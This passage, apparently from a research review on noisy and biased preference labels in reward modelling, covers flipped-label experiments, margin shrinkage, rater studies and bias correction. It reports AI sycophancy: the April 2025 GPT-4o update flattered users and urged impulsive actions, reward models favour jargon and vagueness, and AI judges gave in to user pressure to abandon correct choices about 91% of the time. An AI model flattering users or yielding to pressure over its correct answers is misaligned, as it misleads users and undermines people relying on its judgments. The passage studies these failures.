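*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the existing noise in several datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of a dataset built from Reddit votes, 6% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they labelled each response separately as good or bad. A decent answer that lost to a better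 one would then look mislabelled. Cleanlab also misses any mistake that the model has learned from the labels, so the low figures could be underestimates.

Still, the ranking helps explain why flips hurt HH-RLHF more than UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues had separately suspected that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, because models trained on it lost confidence sooner as flips were added. Existing noise can't fully explain the damage, since SafeRLHF has the lowest estimated noise and Llama2-7B lost a good deal of accuracy there too. SafeRLHF has little redundancy to offset the flips, because models needed at least half of its data to reach 95% of their full-data accuracy.

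The same paper contains a result that seems to favour small, accurate datasets. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. This comparison is probably about safety, where SafeRLHF led at every size, since HH-RLHF led on reasoning. SafeRLHF was made for safety, so its relevance may explain the result as much as its label accuracy. For most datasets and most categories, adding more pairs did not improve RewardBench scores, and sometimes lowered them. Which pairs are collected can apparently matter more than the number of labels or their error rate.

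### Accuracy holds while margins shrink

Wu followed the reward margin as well as accuracy. The experiment used all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and two reward models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu repeated each DeBERTa run with five random seeds and each Gemma run with three. For DeBERTa, accuracy hardly moved at first:

| Labels flipped | Points of accuracy lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
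|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

The average margin on test pairs fell much faster. Based on a curve fitted to the results, it halves when 16% of the labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. For pairs with small margins, flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels multiplies the margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the margin halves at 25% flips. Larger margins shrink faster, and a margin of 3 halves at 15%. The DeBERTa figure falls between these two rates. The Gemma figure is above 25%, the maximum under the formula, and Wu suggests that larger models resist noise better. The Gemma figure is also less certain, since it rests on three seeds and Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%.

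Shen and colleagues found the same loss of confidence across their models and datasets. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability of the preferred response clustered around 50%, usually without crossing it. This could mislead a developer by making a model look better on calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident on RewardBench.

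Whether smaller margins do harm depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of scores, so halving every margin does not change which output is selected. Reinforcement learning weighs the scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer can offset a uniform shrinkage by reducing the penalty's weight $\beta$. Without that adjustment, training slows down. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model arbitrarily slowly if the scores it gives the language model's outputs barely vary. Flips also compress large margins more than small ones, and changing $\beta$ cannot undo that.

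Accuracy can also hide changes in the rankings. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa lost less than 1 point of accuracy, but it ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model. Most of these reversals must have cancelled out, with about as many correcting errors as introducing them. Some reversals would occur between any two training runs. With 30% of labels flipped, 20% of the pairs were reversed.

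The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30%. The flips were unrelated to length, but they weakened the labels' signal about content, so length, a simple cue the model already relied on, made up more of the score. When Wu flipped half of the labels, the scores shrank towards zero, but their order followed length more closely than at any lower flip rate (a rank correlation of 0.39).

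A developer can detect this kind of corruption by comparing a model's verdicts, pair by pair, with those of a clean model. When Wu did this, a standard statistical test detected the corruption in every trial with 20% of labels flipped and in 64% of trials with 10% flipped. But the comparison requires a reference model trained on labels known to be good, which few developers have.

### Which labels an experimenter flips

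In another run, Wu chose which pairs to flip by their margins. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, flipping the smallest-margin pairs changed 40% of the test verdicts, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the largest-margin pairs changed 23%, about the same as flipping 30% of labels at random.

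Wu reasons that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is true when labels are correct, because a correct label changes the model little on a pair it already ranks confidently. But a reversed label on such a pair has a far larger effect, so reversing the clearest pairs should do the most damage. Wu's result also conflicts with the lunar-landing simulation described earlier, in which flipping labels on near-ties did almost no harm.

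Part of the conflict may come from Wu's procedure, which reversed every one of the closest pairs. Raters who can't tell two answers apart will pick the better one about half the time, so their errors largely cancel. Consistently choosing the slightly worse answer is more like a bias that raters share about fine distinctions. That difference doesn't explain why reversing every clear pair had so little effect. The experiment is a weak basis for deciding which pairs to verify until someone repeats it on other data.

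### What the damage does to outputs

To test whether flipped labels affect the answers users would get, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest (best-of-N). A "gold" reward model, standing in for true quality, then scored the selected responses. Selecting with a reward model trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew. With 50% of labels flipped, best-of-N did no better than choosing a response at random.

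Zero gain is expected at 50%, because those labels are random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, gave its chosen response a higher score as N increased. This is because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8, even when the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer who watches only the reward model's own scores would therefore see what looks like steady progress in every case.

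Wu used the clean reward model as the gold model. It was trained on HH-RLHF labels, so it shares whatever biases those labels contain. If crowdworkers preferred confident mistakes, the gold model would reward those mistakes too. The experiment therefore measures only how far random flips pull a reward model away from the crowdworkers' preferences, which may differ from those of careful raters.

Gao and colleagues trained language models on corrupted labels. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, added a set amount of noise and trained the language model on the result with DPO. They then used the reward model to measure the trained model's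 win rate against the original. They ran the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, with noise rates from 5% to 50%.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the next 10 points lowered it by 20–30 points. Training on labels with 45% noise still improved the model, with a win rate above 50%, but training on completely random labels made it slightly worse.

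The curve steepens because, under the exchange rate, a dataset with 30% random errors is worth as much as a clean one 16% of its size, and at 40% errors this falls to 4%. The losses at low error rates hardly matter when there are so many pairs that most are redundant. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as showing that 10% more flips can reduce performance by 30%. That is correct only at the high-error end of the curve, and a developer with 15% error should expect a much smaller loss.

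This design avoids one weakness of the HH-RLHF experiments. The gold model defines the correct labels and is also used to score the outcome, so labels with no added noise contain no errors by the test's standard. However, any bias in the gold model is treated as correct in both the labels and the scoring.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise makes the rater less reliable on close pairs. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each response's score before the comparison, to model an imperfect AI judge. Because all three did similar harm at equal noise rates, they concluded that the rate matters and the type doesn't. But none of the three consistently favours a feature of the response, such as length. A real AI judge that overrates long answers will overrate the next long answer too, whereas the error in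 Gaussian noise is random each time. Their conclusion therefore holds for errors that average out, but they didn't test systematic errors.

Even among these three types of noise, discarding doubtful pairs helped with some and not others. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs with small gaps between the gold scores, which removed more than half of the data at the setting that worked well. This consistently improved results for stochastic and Gaussian noise, because most errors had been on those close pairs. It didn't help with random noise, because errors were just as common in the remaining pairs. Discarding nearly everything except the clearest pairs made results worse for every type of noise. They used the gold model's scores to decide which pairs to drop, but a developer would have to use a less reliable guide. Two simpler measures, a stronger penalty for drifting and more dropout (randomly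 disabling parts of the network during training), didn't help against any of the three.

### Smaller datasets and larger models

In robotics, far less noise can be harmful. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare clips of a robot's movements, found that existing methods often performed poorly when the teachers gave wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the benchmark's experiments, corrupting just 10% of labels could sharply reduce performance.

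Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why robots are more vulnerable. First, researchers in this field try to use as few labels as possible, which leaves few extra labels to offset mistakes. Second, the robot learns while the labels come in, so the data keep changing. A reward model trained on wrong labels steers the robot's behaviour, and the clips for the next round of comparisons come from that behaviour. In their tests with 30% wrong labels, robots lost much of what they had learned in pre-training when they switched to the noisy reward.

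The result does not extend to all robot learning. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* flipped labels in fixed datasets for four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and all the methods declined once the noise rate approached 50%. Because the datasets were fixed, a bad reward could not affect the data collected later. For language models, the shortage of labels is the more relevant half of the explanation. A developer who buys a few hundred verified pairs instead of many thousands of cheap ones loses the redundancy that made the larger datasets so tolerant of errors, so each remaining error does more harm.

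Wu suggests that reward models of 7 to 70 billion parameters may tolerate more corruption than the small ones in the experiment, if the improvement from DeBERTa to Gemma continues. But in experiments by Shen and colleagues, Llama2-7B lost a larger share of its accuracy than the two smaller models on every dataset.

Pan and colleagues ran the largest test. They flipped some of the labels in SafeRLHF and trained reward models, built on language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to predict a score for each response instead of comparing pairs. With ordinary training, the Qwen2.5 version explained 65% of the variation in the correct scores at 7 billion parameters and 69% at 72 billion. A method that filters out labels at odds with those of similar responses raised these figures to 74% and 78%, so the smallest model with filtering beat the largest without it. The gain from filtering was about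 9 percentage points at both sizes, and it did not shrink consistently as Llama2 models got larger either. No model in the comparison was trained on clean labels, so some of the gain may come from the method itself and not from removing errors.

Results are also mixed for problems with checkable answers, where the reward comes from a known solution rather than a rater. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20–30% of the answers were wrong, and it found no safe level of noise. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models already strong at a task can tolerate noisy rewards.

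Larger models also lose accuracy when the label flips depend on what the responses contain. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse from features such as response length, then measured how often a model trained with DPO still ranked clean test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, raising the share of flips from 20% to 40% reduced accuracy from 74% to 65% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 71% to 62% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A 1-billion-parameter model fell from 68% with clean labels to 55% with 30% flips, keeping only 30% of its above-chance accuracy. With random flips at the same rate on the same dataset, Shen and colleagues' model of similar size would have kept about 83% if it had started from the same accuracy. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but the gap is large. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement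 Learning* (2026) found in simulated control tasks that such errors can also be harder to filter out, because they follow the same features that the model is learning from.

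## Evidence on errors that all point the same way

Two papers added both random and "systematic" errors to training ratings. Random errors did far more damage in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, while systematic errors did more in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025). Most of the conflict disappears when we compare what each experiment changed, because neither gave the raters a preference for a feature such as polish or agreement.

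### What the two experiments shifted

*Beyond Binary Preferences* used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters score how much better one response is than another on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3. The paper simulated systematic error by moving a rating one step up or down with equal probability. For random error, it used the random replacements described earlier and also tested higher rates. Accuracy on RewardBench with clean ratings was 84.3%.

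| Share of ratings corrupted | Accuracy after one-step shifts | Accuracy after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

A one-step shift never reverses a preference, because a rating of +1 becomes either +2 or a tie. Upward and downward shifts are equally likely, so they largely cancel across a dataset. Despite the name, they are small random errors that leave hardly any bias for the model to absorb, though the researchers suggest that it absorbed the bias by learning where raters draw the line between one step and the next.

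Sprejer and colleagues trained a small model to predict people's ratings of single responses, from 0 to 10, using the scores that ten AI judges gave each response for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. In place of people, a language model supplied the ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor. With clean ratings, the small model explained about 58% of the variation. It still explained more than 50% when 30% of the characters had random noise of about 3 points in their ratings, but less than 40% when half of them rated everything up to 2 points too high or too low, or squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8.

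This test penalises a model for predicting 8 when the true rating is 6, even if it ranks every response correctly. Preference labels record only which response in a pair is better, so they would not change if a rater added 2 points to every rating or compressed the scale, the distortion that did the most damage here.

A simple formula separates these cases. Suppose a rater's score for a response $y$ is its quality $q(y)$, plus a constant $c$ for generosity, plus $b$ points for each unit of some feature $f(y)$, plus a random error $e$. When the same rater compares responses A and B, the difference is

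$$\big[q(y_A) - q(y_B)\big] + b\,\big[f(y_A) - f(y_B)\big] + (e_A - e_B)$$

The constant cancels, and the random errors average out over many raters. The feature term remains whenever the two responses differ in that feature. Sprejer and colleagues varied $c$, *Beyond Binary Preferences* varied $e$ under two names, and both left $b$ at zero. The constant can still cause errors if a developer builds pairs from ratings by different people, since a mediocre response scored by a generous rater may then beat a good one scored by a strict rater.

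### Agreement with a user's mistake

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is the most thorough analysis of a feature bias. It traces a bias toward sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, from the raters through the reward model to the finished language model.

Suppose a user writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and asks for more about the ceremony. Some responses go along with the date and others correct it. Two agreeing responses share the same flaw, so comparing them reveals nothing about whether raters favour agreement. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$, can do that. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the mixed-pair bias statistic, which for a Bradley-Terry model is

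$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

The average covers the responses the language model would write before RLHF. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, so a positive $B$ means that the reward model has learned to favour agreement.

Because $B$ averages log-odds instead of votes, a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it in the tenth because it grovels so badly. Raters then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09. Random errors can bias $B$ because they weaken strong objections more than mild preferences. If 10% of the labels flip, the 60% preference falls only to 58%, while the 99% rejection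 falls to 89%, and $B$ rises to about +0.08.

The next step is optimisation. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in the earlier formula. For the ideal policy, the one that maximises reward minus the penalty exactly, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{change in rate of agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

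where both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high exponentiated reward. Under light optimisation, the change is roughly

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,G}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and $G$ is the gap in average reward. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more reward and $\beta$ is 1, the rate rises by about 8 points. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same gap adds half a point. A model that is sure of its facts therefore has little to lose from a biased reward model, at least while optimisation is light.

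As optimisation gets heavier, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses becomes a less reliable guide to whether agreement will increase, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring responses. A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if correcting responses score better on average. Best-of-N selection likewise increases agreement when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses.

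Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has unlimited data, so the raters' preference probabilities are known exactly. This assumption matters for the choice between cheap and verified labels because it shows that the bias remains even without sampling error. $B$ depends on who judges and how, so more labels collected from the same raters in the same way only give a more precise estimate of it. This is the bias floor again, in a model of preferences instead of a single average. Real reward models also have limited data and capacity, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge could change how much amplification occurs.

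They then looked for the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user ask whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

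On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. As N grew in best-of-N selection, the selected responses did agree with the user less often on these prompts, and more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher. The researchers had measured the difference in scores on responses from a different language model, so it seems to come from the reward model and not just from one set of responses. The language model also became more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

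The 30–40% figure doesn't establish that raters caused the problem. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may score the wrong response higher even if it has no bias toward agreement, and the experiment did not examine the labels used to train the reward models. The evidence on raters comes from an earlier analysis that Shapira and colleagues cite. In that analysis, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, even after the analysts controlled for its truthfulness.

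Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. A fact check addresses the misconception, but it helps against the appeal of a supportive tone only if the protocol also tells raters to put accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as chatbot users do when they vote. If they are right, user votes are an especially risky kind of cheap label.

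### How far reward models exceed their raters' biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Because any rewriting changes a text, they also rewrote the exaggerated version back to a plain one and compared the two rewrites. For the human judgments, they took the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per feature.

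The four reward models tested were all trained on the same open preference dataset, assembled by Skywork. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement exceeded 50%, and the models favoured the exaggerated version far more often than people did. For lists, disagreement was only around 15%. The models chose the formatted response in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much.

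The least expected result was that the reward models favoured sycophantic responses slightly less often than the human raters did, so they had not magnified that bias. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing crowdworkers with those judges would have made the labels cheaper but more biased towards flattery. All three models are now well out of date, so the gap may be a different size for current judges.

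Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find the source of the reward models' preferences. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. That is 4.4 points above an even split, which seems too small to explain a model's strong preference for jargon, and the researchers conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data.

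Part of the amplification comes from counting only which response the model picks. A reward model that exactly learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would score jargon about 0.18 higher. When two responses are otherwise equal, it would pick the one with jargon every time, while giving that response only a 54% chance of being preferred. Best-of-N selection also takes the highest-scoring response however small the margin, so a slight preference can still have a large effect on what users see.

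The human baseline also has limits. The raters were paid crowdworkers for four of the five features, and the studies took about three to four minutes each. Having to explain their choices probably made the raters more careful than a user clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a reward model that matched their preferences could still be biased. For flattery, such a model would choose the flattering version half the time. With 100 pairs per feature, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of 5 points, small enough to establish the gaps for jargon and vagueness but too large to settle the close cases.

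### A possible bias from working conditions

Raters who work for the same employer may also share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who label distressing material for long periods, under pressure and with little support, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If so, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favor such responses because the raters were exhausted.

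Their calculation shows how a small shift in the labels could grow during training. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall preference for that response rises by $0.20 \times 15 = 3$ points, from 50% to 53%. This adds about 0.12 to the reward margin. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the comforting response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. That factor is 1.13 when $\beta$ is 1 and 3.3 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

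They also separate this shift from the correlation between raters, two problems that are easy to confuse. If raters who work together make similar judgments, their labels contain less independent information. For groups of $n$ raters whose judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of raters shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent raters. Cheap labels are therefore less informative than the same number of independent labels, even if each group errs in its own direction and the errors cancel across groups. The 3-point shift is separate and would remain even if every rater worked alone.

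The percentages and the correlation are illustrations, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers screen violent or abusive posts. None of it was measured in preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could count against their idea if they fail, but testing the most direct one, that raters come to favour validating responses as their exposure grows, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. Fact-checking would do little to correct such a bias, because a comforting response and a brisk one can be equally accurate.

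### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

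The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead because of the user trial. That trial relied on the same kind of quick approval as the new reward signal. Users who reward agreement with a click during training will probably do the same in a trial, so a larger trial would have made the result look more certain. The testers made far fewer judgments, but OpenAI later said it should have given their doubts more weight. Even the testers didn't identify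 the problem as sycophancy, and most of their concern was about tone and style.

### Reversed scores in UltraFeedback

A systematic error can also come from software. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the UltraFeedback dataset. *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, the paper that introduced it, reports more than 1 million pieces of feedback on 250,000 conversations. GPT-4 rated each response on several qualities, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

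In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the preferred responses by overall score and read the ones at the top. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that many were bad, and that GPT-4's own critiques of them were highly negative even though the recorded score was usually 10. A bug report from the Argilla team, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), explained that responses given the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones. dvsrepo checked a few hundred responses with a score of 10 and concluded from the critiques that most of the responses were useless.

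This error favoured only the worst responses, so passing more of GPT-4's judgments through the same faulty step would have repeated it. The team had narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. While working on a fix, Argilla stopped using the overall score and ranked responses by the mean of four ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. That switch changed the preferred response in about half of the dataset.

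The bug cannot explain all of those changes, since 2,000 faulty examples are far too few. Most of the changes must have occurred because two summaries of the same judge's opinions led to different winners. Neither summary is simply correct. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of the UltraFeedback labels, points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, combining four scores into one verdict means choosing between values.

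Argilla then trained a model, Notus, with the same recipe as Zephyr, an earlier model that had learned from the overall scores. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark based on win rates, compared with Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34. Although half of the preferred responses had changed, the benchmark results were nearly the same, so a developer looking only at those results would have had little reason to suspect the data. Reading a few of the top-rated responses was enough to reveal the fault, partly because readers could compare the scores with the critiques.

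### Correcting a bias without checking every label

A developer who knows what the bias is may be able to remove it without relabelling the dataset. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement. On prompts that contain a false belief, the reward becomes $r - \lambda A$, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}\right)$$

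If every agreeing response scored 0.5 higher than every correcting one, $\lambda$ would be 0.5 and would cancel the advantage exactly. The paper proves that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already has. The paper doesn't test the penalty, but it cites an experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

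The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, including in responses that never endorse the user's mistake but frame everything around it. Any detector will miss some cases, and optimisation will tend to favour the responses it misses. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict someone who correctly says that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. Somebody therefore still has to verify the claim in each prompt, though this takes less work than checking every response if each prompt has many responses.

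Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. Nobody had to judge the new pairs, because making a losing response more vague should not make it the winner. The average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, but the results varied by feature:

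| Feature | Change in disagreement with raters (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method worsened results for lists and sycophancy, the two features that the reward models had not favored more than the raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, though changes of 4 or 5 points on 100 pairs may be partly due to chance. The explanation is convincing for lists, since people wanted the formatting. For sycophancy, it depends on whether the raters were right to choose the flattering response half the time. If they were not, a model that moves away from their choices may have improved.

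Whether a correction helps therefore depends on knowing how much of the feature people should want. The 300 human judgments per feature in this study were enough to show which biases were large, but smaller biases require more. About 500 independent judgments on pairs that differ in a feature are needed to distinguish a 54.4% preference for it from an even split with reasonable confidence. That is still a tiny share of a typical dataset, and the developer can apply the result to all of it. Some biases may also shrink without correction. In WorldPM, which trained reward models on millions of forum votes, a preference for longer responses shrank with scale.

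Sprejer and colleagues' experiment shows why those few judgments have to be trustworthy. When they made the AI judges' scores too generous or too harsh, the model that combined the scores stayed fairly accurate, while a plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power. The combining model could learn how each judge's scores were biased by comparing them with the target ratings, but when the target ratings themselves were biased, it had nothing to compare them with.

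Factual errors are the hardest case for all these methods. Software can count words, detect lists and recognise jargon, so a developer can penalise them or balance the data. A wrong date has no surface feature that software can detect in the same way. The response that said the Suez Canal opened in 1859 was detailed and confident, but so are many correct responses, and a penalty on detail or confidence would lower their scores too. To penalise the error itself, the developer would need a detector with access to the correct date.

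## Studies of raters: what quick judgments miss and what checking costs

A rater can find the Suez Canal's opening date in seconds, but asking raters to look things up doesn't mean that they will. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers in their 2023 experiment to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the workers still missed many errors, especially in assertive responses. These are the shares of responses in which they and the researchers found a factual error:

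| Tone of the response | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in assertive responses, compared with just over half of those in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages work out to only about 6 errors in the cautious sample and 14 in the assertive one, so it isn't clear that assertive responses contain more errors in general. But the 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive responses is too large to be due to chance.

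The pay helps explain it, because a worker who looked up several dates would have earned less per hour than one who guessed. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair they checked, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent at most about 2 minutes 45 seconds per pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses, look for seven kinds of error in each response, and give both an overall score.

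Lack of time to search can't be the whole explanation, though. Crowdworkers also had to mark responses that misrepresented information in the prompt, which they could check without leaving the page. They found this error in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. The crowdworkers weren't ignoring the task, either. In a related experiment, raters scored responses written for a different prompt below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these responses as less factual, although the truth of a claim doesn't depend on the prompt. Apparently they formed a general impression and inferred the errors from it.

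Raters who had gone through the checklist of errors did give overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only quality. A protocol can therefore lead raters to give errors more weight without making the raters much better at finding them.

### Why a written reason is not a check

Some protocols ask raters to justify each choice in writing. In 2026, Wu tested how closely such reasons are tied to the choices. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had chosen on a new page and asked why it was better. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

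Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu sorted the 200 written reasons by what they referred to:

| Content of the written reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
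| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

For a prompt about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed a response that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

A participant could miss a swap and still have made the right choice originally. The page showed only one response, without a label, so participants had to rely on memory. About a third of the reasons drew on the response they had originally chosen. Professional labelling platforms often keep both responses on screen, which would probably make swaps easier to notice. Wu also used language models to sort the reasons, although people reviewed the classification by content.

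The reasons people wrote for unnoticed swaps were as long as their ordinary ones and took as long to write, so a supervisor reading them would have had little chance of telling them apart. Writing a reason after choosing also can't improve the choice unless the rater can change it. A developer who wants evidence that a rater checked would do better to ask for something only a check can produce, such as the page that gives the canal's opening date or an input that makes the program crash.

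The participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If 25% of the existing labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, and the errors are independent, the participants were wrong about 38% of the time. It would take about 17 of their labels to match one perfect label. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste and from pairs of responses of similar quality, so 38% is better read as an upper estimate of the share of choices that checking could correct.

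Wu put fifteen AI judges through a similar test by telling each one, falsely, that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. Some of the others relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The judges did much worse when a user correctly recalled their choice but urged them to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen judges. A human reviewer who argues with an AI judge will therefore often change its answer, whether or not the reviewer is right.

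### When raters have three or ten minutes

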